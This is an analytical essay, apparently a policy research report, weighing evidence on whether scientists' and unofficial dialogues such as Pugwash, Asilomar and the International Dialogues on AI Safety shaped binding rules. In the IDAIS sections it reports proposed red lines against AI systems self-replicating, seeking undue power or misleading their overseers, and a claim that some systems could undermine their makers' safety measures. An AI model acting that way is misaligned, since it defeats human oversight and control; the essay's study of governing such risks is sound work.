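If several companies publish policies in the last days before a deadline, the deadline probably affected when they published, but it may not have affected whether they wrote the policies. A company might also hold back a finished policy to announce it at the summit, in which case the summit delayed its publication.

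Copied text can show where a rule came from if the wording is unusual. Two documents may both call for "robust testing" independently, but a shared mistake or odd definition is unlikely to be a coincidence. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay, describes a joint glossary of AI terms from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, but finds no mechanism that carries the definitions into the work of NIST, the American standards body. If NIST adopted one of the odder definitions, that would be good evidence of influence at step 2, though an investigator would still have to check which text came first and whether both had borrowed from a third.

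A match between a dialogue's proposals and a later agreement can be weak evidence that the dialogue influenced the agreement. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), the report of a Princeton University policy workshop, compares proposals from unofficial US–Iran talks with the interim nuclear deal of November 2013. The proposals included a limit on uranium enrichment of between 3.5% and 5%, and in the deal Iran agreed not to enrich beyond 5%. But almost anyone negotiating over Iranian uranium would have asked for a limit. Two of the three texts that the report lists as outcomes of the talks are magazine articles by three Americans from the Rockefeller dialogue, and Slim records that these three, not the group, decided to publish the earlier one. Secret official talks also took place before the deal, so ideas could have passed from the officials to the people who wrote the proposals.

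Allen and colleagues' better evidence is that Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, and Puneet Talwar, a White House official, had both taken part in unofficial talks before they negotiated the deal. But people with careers like theirs tend to be invited to such talks and later chosen as negotiators, so the two men might have negotiated with each other even without the earlier talks.

The best witnesses are the people who made the decision. The boldest claim in Slim's review comes from an American participant, who said that the group had convinced key officials that the Iranian regime was not about to collapse. The claim would be stronger if it came from one of those officials. But officials have their own biases. Slim cites Cynthia Chataway's interviews with former American diplomats, many of whom saw unofficial diplomats as "meddlers" and may be reluctant to give them credit. An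 interviewer will learn more by asking officials where an idea came from, and what else they considered, before mentioning the meeting.

### What scholars of unofficial diplomacy measure

Scholars of Track II diplomacy use the word "transfer" for the passage of ideas from a meeting to officials or the public. Inclusive Peace (2023) calls the concept ambiguous and hard to put into practice. Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy*, a study of dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, breaks it into three questions: whether the talks led participants to think about security more cooperatively, whether their ideas reached the wider society, and whether they influenced official policy. Only influence on policy would move a government above step 1. Founders Pledge quotes Kaye as finding that the main effect in the Middle East was a "vast network of influential policy elites" more open to cooperation.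 Such a network may matter a great deal later, but it isn't yet a change in what a government does.

Esra Çuhadar compared four Israeli–Palestinian dialogues that used similar methods and addressed the same conflict, so neither factor could easily explain why some did better than others. Fisher and colleagues report that she found transfer suffered when ideas reached only one side, however close the participants were to their leaders, and when leaders wouldn't push the ideas in negotiations. She also found that American and other mediators were important in carrying insights into the official talks. Her comparison is more useful than another success story because most of the evidence on transfer consists of single cases.

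Many practitioners doubt that anyone can measure a meeting's influence on what people do. Jones (2021) writes in *Best Practices in Track Two Diplomacy* that the field poses unusual research problems because it is operational and often confidential. A director at the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, called Track Two diplomacy "impervious to standard metrics of program evaluation" in an endorsement of Jones's earlier book, *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*. Nadim Rouhana, in a chapter of the National Research Council's *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000), wanted researchers to work out how a workshop's small goals connect to the course of a conflict, but granted that measuring long-term effects directly may be infeasible.

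Allen and colleagues, who interviewed 80 organisers and participants, think advocates do themselves a disservice by saying such things. They point to Tobias Böhmelt's data on 345 instances of Track II diplomacy in 70 conflicts. According to Founders Pledge, Böhmelt found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks supported it, but Founders Pledge calls this weak evidence because of selection effects. Unofficial talks may be easier to arrange where a settlement is already close, which would make them look effective even if they contributed nothing.

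The Princeton group also suggested surveying participants before, during and after a dialogue, but surveys measure attitudes, which are a poor guide to behaviour. Fisher and colleagues cite evidence that gains in attitude can reverse after people go home. They also cite a study by Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren in which contact between religious groups had little effect on prejudice but reduced discrimination, which a questionnaire about prejudice would not have shown. For AI dialogues, Guest and colleagues advise organisers to choose people who are keen to work on safety. Such people will already be worried when they arrive, so a survey may show no change even if the meeting later affects a government.

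Allen and colleagues are right that organisers could measure more than they do. But most claims about AI meetings concern later actions, such as what a ministry did two years afterwards, and a survey of attendees can't settle those claims.

Another approach is to study only the biggest successes. A reader commenting on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that policy work gets nearly all its impact from a few large wins, so an evaluator mainly needs to know how large they were. This approach can show what a dialogue is capable of at its best, but not how often dialogues succeed, which a funder choosing the next one would also need to know.

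### What organisers could write down first

Organisers could make their claims much easier to test by recording, before a meeting, what they expect it to change. They could give an independent evaluator a dated, sealed note that names the decision they hope to influence, who will make it and by when. "The ministry will publish a threshold for dangerous capabilities by next March" is easier to test than "build trust between experts", a goal that can hardly fail.

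The note should also contain a forecast of how likely the decision would be without the meeting, preferably from an outsider, since organisers have an interest in making it low. One forecast proves little, but suppose twenty meetings each aim at a different decision that was forecast to have a 20% chance of happening anyway. If the forecasts were right and the meetings had no effect, about four of the decisions would happen on average, and ten or more would happen only about once in 400 tries, provided the decisions were independent. Ten decisions would therefore be strong evidence that either the forecasts were too low or the meetings had an effect.

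Companies could deposit their existing plans and drafts with the same evaluator before they signed a pledge. This would deal with much of the selection problem, although some companies would refuse. For closed meetings, organisers could keep a list of who briefed which official and when, and seal it for some years. Founders Pledge notes that good organisers may debrief participants to guard against disinformation. Organisers could also use the debrief to ask which ideas were new and what each participant planned to do with them. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* recommends a series of such snapshots over time, which would show whether those intentions lasted.

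Randomised experiments are possible in a few cases, though not for a one-off summit. Organisers who plan to brief many legislators after a dialogue could draw lots to decide which offices to visit first, then compare what the two groups did before the second was briefed.

Allen and colleagues want funders to require independent evaluators and to reserve a fixed share of each budget for them. Without such a rule, organisers have little reason to write down predictions, because a failed one would be awkward to explain in the next grant application.

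## Did earlier scientists' meetings lead to binding rules?

Defenders of AI safety meetings often cite the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. Binding rules followed in each case, but it is less clear that the meetings caused them.

### Pugwash and missile defence

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test went wrong and showered the crew of a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, killing one of them. The next year Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists and thinkers published a manifesto urging scientists to meet and discuss the danger. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries did so in the Canadian village of Pugwash. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how the organisers came to invite people as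 individuals, keep the discussions private and publish a statement of the main findings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety follow the same model.

Gottstein and Matz (2007), in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, credit Pugwash with helping to lay the groundwork for five arms treaties between 1963 and 1993. They give no evidence for this, and Gottstein himself had taken part in Pugwash. Their list includes the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme, so even a binding rule may not change much.

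Scholars have most closely examined the claim about another treaty on the list, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two small missile defence sites each, and later to one. American scientists wanted to limit defences for two reasons. If one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more of them to get through. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only the missiles the enemy had left.

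According to Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*, American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists of this at Pugwash and related meetings, and the Soviet scientists then persuaded their leaders. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* checks each step of this account, which amounts to process tracing.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the idea to an American epistemic community rather than to Pugwash. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, agree on what causes a problem and how to test claims about it, and want the same policy. Some of these experts already worked for the government, so the idea could reach American decision-makers without Pugwash. Jerome Wiesner, for example, helped to run an official study that convinced him nobody could protect the American people in a nuclear war, and he went on to advise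 the president. In Adler's account, the American government adopted the experts' theory and took it into negotiations with the Soviets.

The evidence that Pugwash changed Soviet scientists' minds is fairly strong. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after more informal meetings, he was sympathetic to it, and two American scientists who knew him credited those meetings with the change. When Pugwash began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear strategy with each other. Some Soviet citizens who never attended reached the same view by reading American articles, but Evangelista thinks they were unusually independent-minded.

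It is much harder to show that the scientists then persuaded their leaders. They were well connected, some of them to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, but almost no record survives of what they told him. According to notes of a 1994 interview (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*), Evangelista had found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites an item from a February 1960 session of the Communist Party's Secretariat, on sending Soviet scientists to a Pugwash meeting about nuclear tests. This shows that the leadership took an interest, but it would have done so whether it meant to learn from the scientists or only to control them.

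The timing also fits poorly with Evangelista's account. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the danger of missile defences to the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin rejected the argument, although the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation had become receptive to it three years earlier. Soviet officials later used the American reasoning themselves, but perhaps only to show that they were ready to negotiate.

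Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control agreement with the United States, and they may have concluded that missile defence didn't work, in which case they would have given up almost nothing by accepting a ban. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* rates this explanation and Evangelista's as about equally likely, which leaves at most a 50% chance that Soviet consent depended on the scientists. The post nevertheless calls Pugwash a "big win". One reader objected that its evidence supports only a weaker claim, that the leaders already favoured a limit and the scientists made them somewhat more likely to accept one.

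If the leaders did think missile defence was useless, the treaty was also shallow in Downs and his co-authors' sense, because it banned something neither side was about to build. According to the post itself, the treaty probably did little to slow the arms race directly. But it was part of the first bilateral arms control agreement between the two countries, and later talks built on it.

Evangelista's case is stronger for the 1980s, when he finds that disarmament advocates had considerable success in changing Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence. Soviet scientists advised their government to rely on countermeasures rather than copy Ronald Reagan's plan for defences in space, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. But countermeasures were much cheaper, so the advice again suited the government's interests. Evangelista finds that after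 1989, when Soviet politics opened up, such advocates could campaign more freely but achieved less, because a few powerful leaders had been easier to influence than a crowded political system.

### Asilomar and genetic engineering

The evidence that scientists' talk led to rules is better for genetic engineering. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria toxins or resistance to antibiotics that they didn't naturally have, and the other would splice DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, which it did that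 October.

Berg later wrote that researchers everywhere kept to the pause. He was not a neutral source, but nobody seems to have found a serious breach. Researchers wanted to do these experiments and nobody could have punished them for going ahead, so this is a rare case of talk alone reaching step 4 on the scale in the previous section. It helped that the pause was narrow and everyone expected it to be short.

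In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to end the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and a few experiments would stay off limits. Some scientists opposed the restrictions, including James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium.

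The NIH's committee met right after the conference and recommended using its conclusions as interim rules. In June 1976 the NIH issued its own detailed guidelines, and their introduction described this sequence, so the link between the conference and the rules is very clearly documented. The letter may have mattered more than the conference, though, since the NIH had set up its committee four months before Asilomar. The NIH might well have written rules without the conference, but they would probably have come later and been different.

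The guidelines worked because the NIH could enforce them without a new law. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most of those in the United States depended on NIH money, so the agency made compliance a condition of its grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal funding after he tried gene therapy on patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval. Private companies did not have to comply, although many said they would. Congress considered several bills that would have covered companies too, but passed none.

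The scientists also benefited from the meeting, which let them resume their research on terms they had largely written. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright argued that the scientists had reduced a political question to a technical one about containment, which helped them keep control of their field. The organisers had deliberately left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. The public had almost no say at Asilomar, but in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them.

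Asilomar is weaker evidence that meetings prevent disasters. Scientists came to think most of the experiments were much less dangerous than they had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978. Berg himself doubted the model would work elsewhere. In *Nature* in 2008, he urged scientists at public institutions to work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once companies dominated the research.

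### The ozone agreements

Defenders cite the ozone agreements, which governments rather than scientists negotiated, because a strong text soon followed a weak one. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 was legally binding but set no limit on any chemical. Its members promised to do research, share information and take "appropriate measures". Two and a half years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely. The world has now phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*.

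Vienna deserves some credit, because the conference there also passed a resolution asking for negotiations on a protocol, to finish in 1987 if possible. Governments therefore had a forum and a target date before they had agreed on any limits. AI summit declarations that promise only further discussion are much vaguer.

But the situation also changed greatly between the two texts. In May 1985, two months after Vienna, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The hole alarmed the public, though nobody had yet proved its cause when the negotiators met in Montreal, and Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, maintained that it played no part in the talks. In September 1986 DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would support international limits. American manufacturers feared that without such limits their own government would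 restrict them but not their foreign competitors, and DuPont could also hope to profit from selling substitutes.

The United States also had an unusually strong interest in acting. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports official American estimates that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Making the same cuts alone would still have brought it about $1.4 trillion. Even if the benefits were greatly overestimated, cutting CFCs was the better choice for the United States whatever other countries did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Other governments were more reluctant, and the protocol put pressure on them by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out.

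Experts did influence this process. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials had pushed governments towards strict controls. Benedick gave much of the credit to an informal workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986, where delegates could discuss options without defending official positions. DuPont changed its stance the same month, so it is hard to tell how much the workshop achieved. In *Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial*, the Spanish version of a 1992 essay, Adler and Haas accept that cooperation may depend on how far states put their power behind practices that experts helped to create. Gottstein, in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*, expects scientists to have most influence early, when negotiators are setting the agenda and clarifying the issues.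 Both views fit the ozone case, in which chemists identified the problem but couldn't have made Europe's CFC producers agree to cuts.

### How often does this work?

People remember these cases because rules followed. No one has compiled a full list of scientists' meetings that could show how many led to no rules, but research on treaties gives a rough idea of how often international agreements achieve their aims.

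Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed studies that tried to measure treaties' effects. They searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, as Hoffman explains in an article for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 quantitative evaluations. They pooled the results of the 82 stronger studies. Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not.

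*Lessons for COP30* describes this as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that figure is an estimate of how many treaties exist. Even if each of the 224 studies had examined a different treaty, they would have covered fewer than one in a thousand. Researchers also tend to study well-known treaties with good data, which may not be typical. Some treaties can also differ from the average, and the Montreal Protocol is probably one of them.

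Sceptics can point to the review's finding that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers to use enforcement more. Supporters can Point to the finding that where treaties did work, they seemed to do so by changing what governments regard as normal rather than through slow legal processes. A declaration without legal force might do the same, but the review can't confirm this because it covered only treaties. If most binding agreements fall short, non-binding ones are unlikely to do better.

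Figures for the G7 look far more encouraging, but they include credit for partly kept promises. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored members' compliance with summit promises for decades, and the average is about three-quarters. The researchers give each member 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none, then convert the average to a percentage. If four of the seven countries keep a promise, two partly keep it and one does nothing, the average is 3/7, or 0.43, which becomes 71%. If all seven only partly keep it, the score is 50%.

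A summit can produce hundreds of promises, and the group assesses only a selection, concentrating on those it considers priorities. A bigger problem is that a government can earn full marks by promising something it already planned to do, such as a vaccine programme it has already budgeted for. Downs and his co-authors saw the same problem in treaties.

### What the successes had in common

After the bombing of Hiroshima, scientists' organisations in the United States and Britain called for international control of nuclear weapons to prevent an arms race, as Kraft and colleagues describe. Their campaign failed, although many of these scientists had built the bomb and had at least as much authority as those who later went to Pugwash or Asilomar, and their warning was just as grave. They were asking the United States to give up its monopoly and the Soviet Union to give up hope of a bomb of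 its own. In June 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, offering to give up its atomic weapons once international control was in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the United States did not accept the Soviet counter-proposal.

The later successes required much less. The NIH guidelines let research resume, CFC producers could switch to substitutes, and missile defences may not have worked anyway. The demands were also specific. Berg's letter named the experiments to postpone, and the Montreal Protocol listed the chemicals to cut. In each case, someone with the power to act took up the idea, whether an agency that could withhold grants, a handful of Soviet leaders or governments that could restrict trade. Gottstein and Matz list advice sent "to the wrong address" among the reasons governments ignore scientists, and Berg's group avoided that mistake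 by writing to the agency that paid for the work.

Three cases picked for their success can't prove that these conditions are necessary, but they suggest that binding rules will be harder to get for AI. Few companies can train frontier models, much as few laboratories could splice genes in 1974, but these companies expect to earn a great deal by going ahead. They are also privately funded, so no research agency can stop them by withholding a grant. People who meet to seek binding rules for these companies therefore have to persuade a government, which will probably be easier if they ask for something the companies can do without giving up their main business.

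## What have the International Dialogues on AI Safety changed?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest AI equivalent to the Pugwash conferences, and the people behind them draw the comparison. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits Pugwash with helping to bring about several arms treaties and presents IDAIS as its successor. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge.

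Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. They were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now teaches at Tsinghua University. Further dialogues followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026.

### How a dialogue works

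The Safe AI Forum, a small American non-profit, runs the series. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* reports that the Forum's founders, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, had worked on the first dialogue with FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation. The Forum began as a FAR.AI project and later became independent. It takes no money from AI companies.

Heide also co-wrote the guide to AI safety dialogues by Guest and colleagues. It was published on 31 October 2023, the date the organisers give for the Oxford dialogue, so it shows how at least one organiser was thinking at the start, but it isn't independent evidence that the design works. Its three authors admitted that they had little experience of such dialogues and had taken most of their advice from Pugwash, Asilomar, a series of workshops on AI ethics, and handbooks for mediators in violent conflicts.

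They advised organisers to invite people who are willing to look beyond official positions and are well connected to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence. The signers listed on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* fit this advice. The head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance signed in Beijing, and a researcher from Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, also signed in Shanghai. Seven people, including the four conveners, signed all of the first four statements.

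The scientists write their statement before they meet the people they want to persuade. In Beijing, their discussions on the first day led to the text, and on the second day they took it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. Officials therefore receive a finished proposal and don't bargain over its wording. In Venice the two groups overlapped, because Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, both received the statement as a policymaker and signed it.

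Guest and colleagues wanted participants to look for the truth together rather than negotiate, but a consensus statement needs some negotiation. Two published versions of the Venice text show signs of that negotiation. In Gardels's version, the target for safety research funding is a third of all spending on AI research and development, while in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) it is only "a significant fraction". If Gardels printed an earlier draft, someone weakened the target before IDAIS published its version.

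Guest and colleagues expected most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions afterwards, and participants learn more worth passing on when everyone can speak freely. The published text is for everyone else, and famous names draw more attention to it. But naming participants carries a political risk. In the 1960s the Johnson administration kept its distance from Pugwash because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. The guide suggests naming only some participants as a compromise. IDAIS publishes the signers' names and a short summary of the discussions, so outsiders can see what the signers agreed to but not whether anyone changed their mind.

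The guide recommends neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, but the organisers held two of the five dialogues in China. This probably helped them reach the Chinese government, since IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials at both. Its summaries of the first four dialogues mention no similar meeting with American officials. If the series has influenced a major AI power, it is more likely to be China than the United States.

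### What the scientists asked for

The Oxford statement, published in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, recommended red lines for AI systems. Any system that crossed one would be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, and governments would maintain the ability to carry out the shutdown. Developers would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their most advanced systems would not cross a line.

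In Beijing the scientists said what the lines should be. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself, or create systems at least as capable, unless humans explicitly approve and assist;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons;
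- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross one of the other lines.

The line on power would be hard to apply, because it depends on what counts as "unduly". The signers wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and to make access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. Developers would have to prove that their systems were safe, and both they and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

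Few of these ideas were new. Guest and colleagues had already suggested that dialogues discuss licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release and the tracking of large computing clusters, a plan they took from papers by leading researchers in AI governance. A government that adopts one of these measures may have got the idea from those papers rather than from the dialogues.

The Venice meeting was about how to enforce the red lines, and it produced three proposals.

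| Venice proposal | What it would involve | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness | An international body that brings together national AI safety authorities, which would register models, share reports of incidents and prepare for disasters | Governments |
| Safety assurance | A "safety case", meaning a quantitative argument that a powerful system is safe, before its release; independent audits; monitoring afterwards | Developers would make the case; governments would require tests and audits, and could have experts approve the case |
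| Safety and verification research | Global funds for ways to check developers' safety claims and, later, those of other states | Governments, philanthropists, companies and experts |

Futurism complained that the Venice signers were vague about what the risks were and how they might arise. The complaint is fair if you read only the text, though the signers referred readers to the Beijing red lines.

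The Shanghai dialogue dealt with deception by AI systems. The scientists said that some existing systems could undermine their makers' safety measures and were inclined to do so. They again asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring, and proposed an international body to help verify that red lines are not crossed. They also wanted developers to design systems to be safe from the start.

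In London the scientists shifted their focus to the threat from criminals and terrorists. In their statement, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published in full, they predicted that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, which could help somebody build a dangerous virus. They treated loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai, mostly as a later danger.

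This narrower subject may suit governments better. The United States and China both have reason to fear a terrorist with a powerful model, whereas the Beijing red lines would have restrained their own leading companies. But the demand for delayed releases would also restrain those companies.

### Did governments use the statements?

After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang said that "many governments", including China's, had used the series' results and statements as a reference in writing their policies and regulations (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). This is the boldest claim made for the series. If he is right, the series reached at least step 2 on the four-step scale, where an actor writes the words into its own rules.

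Zhang is well placed to know what Chinese officials read. But he co-founded the series, and he didn't name a policy, a regulation or an official. A founder might well say this even if officials had shown only polite interest. Suppose there was a 90% chance of such a remark if the claim was true and a 60% chance if it wasn't. An investigator who had thought the claim 25% likely would then raise that only to 33%.

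The reports from Beijing are more specific about the audience. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the officials who heard the proposal "expressed enthusiasm" about it. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the presence of Chinese officials as a sign of tacit official endorsement. Both accounts show that the message reached people in government, but neither identifies anything they did with it, and praising a statement does not commit an official to anything.

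The Seoul summit offers better evidence of influence. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, spoke at the ministers' session in May 2024, about ten weeks after the Beijing dialogue. He offered the dialogue's five red lines as a model, mentioning deception and autonomous replication in particular. The ministers' statement named both among the abilities that could create severe risks. It also described replication "without explicit human approval", a phrase that appears in the Beijing text.

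The match is some evidence of copying, but it is weak because it consists of only four ordinary words. Officials usually settle such texts before ministers meet, so Tse's speech probably came too late to affect the wording. The officials could have read the Beijing statement earlier, but they could also have borrowed from American researchers who test AI models and had been writing about autonomous replication since 2023. China, where the dialogue had the best access to officials, did not sign the ministers' statement.

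### Was Chinese policy already moving?

Chinese policy changed during 2024. In July the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to oversee AI safety. In September a national standards committee published a framework that warned of AI systems replicating themselves and trying to take control from humans. The Beijing dialogue, six months earlier, could have shaped the framework, but the Venice dialogue can't have, because it ended only the day before the framework appeared.

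Yet Chinese officials were worried about loss of control before the first dialogue. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a July 2023 speech to the Security Council in which Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, said the world must keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse". He also said that people must always be able to stop it. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, one day after the date of the Oxford statement, which was much too soon for the statement to have persuaded China to sign. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists this signature alongside a joint statement with France and plans for an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which suggests a wider shift in Chinese diplomacy.

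The Chinese government knew about the risk of losing control of AI before IDAIS began, so the dialogues can't have first alerted it to the problem. They may still have had a smaller effect, by helping officials move from a general fear of losing control to a list of specific dangers, such as self-replication. An investigator should test that second claim.

### The same people, by other routes

These scientists can also influence policy outside the dialogues, so even proof that one of them had changed a policy wouldn't show that the dialogues did. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Russell, Yao and Zhang among its contributors. Zeng Yi, who signed the first three IDAIS statements, has served on a UN advisory body on AI. The Chinese scientists hold senior posts at institutions that advise their government.

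The overlap also makes it hard to trace where a phrase came from. In London the scientists warned that AI was lowering the floor for who can cause harm and raising the ceiling on how much. Nine months earlier, *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI* (2025) had also warned that AI could "raise the ceiling" on biological harm. Yao, Zeng and Tse all signed that statement, which came from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. If a ministry now used the phrase in a rule on DNA orders, the wording alone would not show which statement it came from.

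Unlike private advice, a dialogue can still show an official that a worry is shared abroad. A Chinese official may discount a warning from Yao as one man's opinion, but that is harder to do if Yao can show that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and a researcher at Anthropic signed the same text. However, the organisers pick people who are likely to be worried, so the official should not make too much of their unanimity. The same caution applies to the philosopher Toby Ord's remark, reported by Silicon UK, that there was "remarkable agreement" in Beijing.

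Events may have mattered more than either route. On 7 April 2026, ten days before the London dialogue, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The London signers asked developers to let trusted defenders use such models before releasing them more widely. A government that now demands restricted access may be responding more to Anthropic's decision than to the scientists' request.

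### Red lines after Beijing

The clearest effect of the dialogues may be their influence on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the appeal by more than 200 people described earlier. In July 2025 the Shanghai signers called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", and two months later the Global Call asked governments for "clear and verifiable red lines". Russell's research centre at Berkeley was one of the three organisations that led the campaign, according to a report carried by The Verge Today. The campaign may have taken the idea from the dialogue, or Russell and his colleagues may have brought it to both.

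In either case, the campaigners were asking governments to act, which implies that governments had not yet done enough. Two of the same three organisations returned to the United Nations in September 2026 with AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Scientists had put recursive self-improvement on the Beijing list two and a half years earlier.

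### What would settle it

The dialogues have clearly reached step 1, since people met and signed statements. The match between the Beijing and Seoul texts makes step 2 plausible for at least one phrase, and Zhang's claim is weak evidence that step 2 happened in China. Steps 3 and 4 would require a new budget, a law with penalties or a delayed model, and no public account from the organisers or the press connects a dialogue to any of these.

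The drafts of the Seoul ministers' statement would be the most useful record. If they contained the words "explicit human approval" before 11 March 2024, when the Beijing dialogue ended, the scientists' statement was not their source. If the words were added later, comments on the draft might show which government proposed them and why. The drafting history of China's September 2024 framework could likewise settle the larger question, but outsiders are unlikely to see it soon.

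Zhang could help much sooner by naming the policies he had in mind, and the Safe AI Forum could let an independent evaluator see its records of who briefed which officials.

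## Did unofficial talks prepare the US–China government agreements on AI?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A group of American and Chinese experts had already reached the same view in private. If any unofficial talks on AI have prepared an agreement between governments, these are the most likely to have done so. The two governments have since agreed on other things, which the experts may also have influenced.

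The experts take part in a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has run with Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy since 2019. By May 2024, when the first official talks took place, the organisers had held nine meetings with money from the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute, which also hosted the scientists' dialogue in Venice. Shortly before those official talks, they wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* that they had kept their own meetings quiet partly to help the two governments become confident enough to deal with each other directly. But Biden and Xi had already endorsed an official dialogue in November 2023, so the organisers were not predicting that the governments would agree to talk.

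### Control over nuclear weapons

According to Brookings, the two teams of experts agreed that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and take responsibility for it. At least six months after the experts published their statement, Biden and Xi made one in Lima that was almost identical apart from the clause on responsibility.

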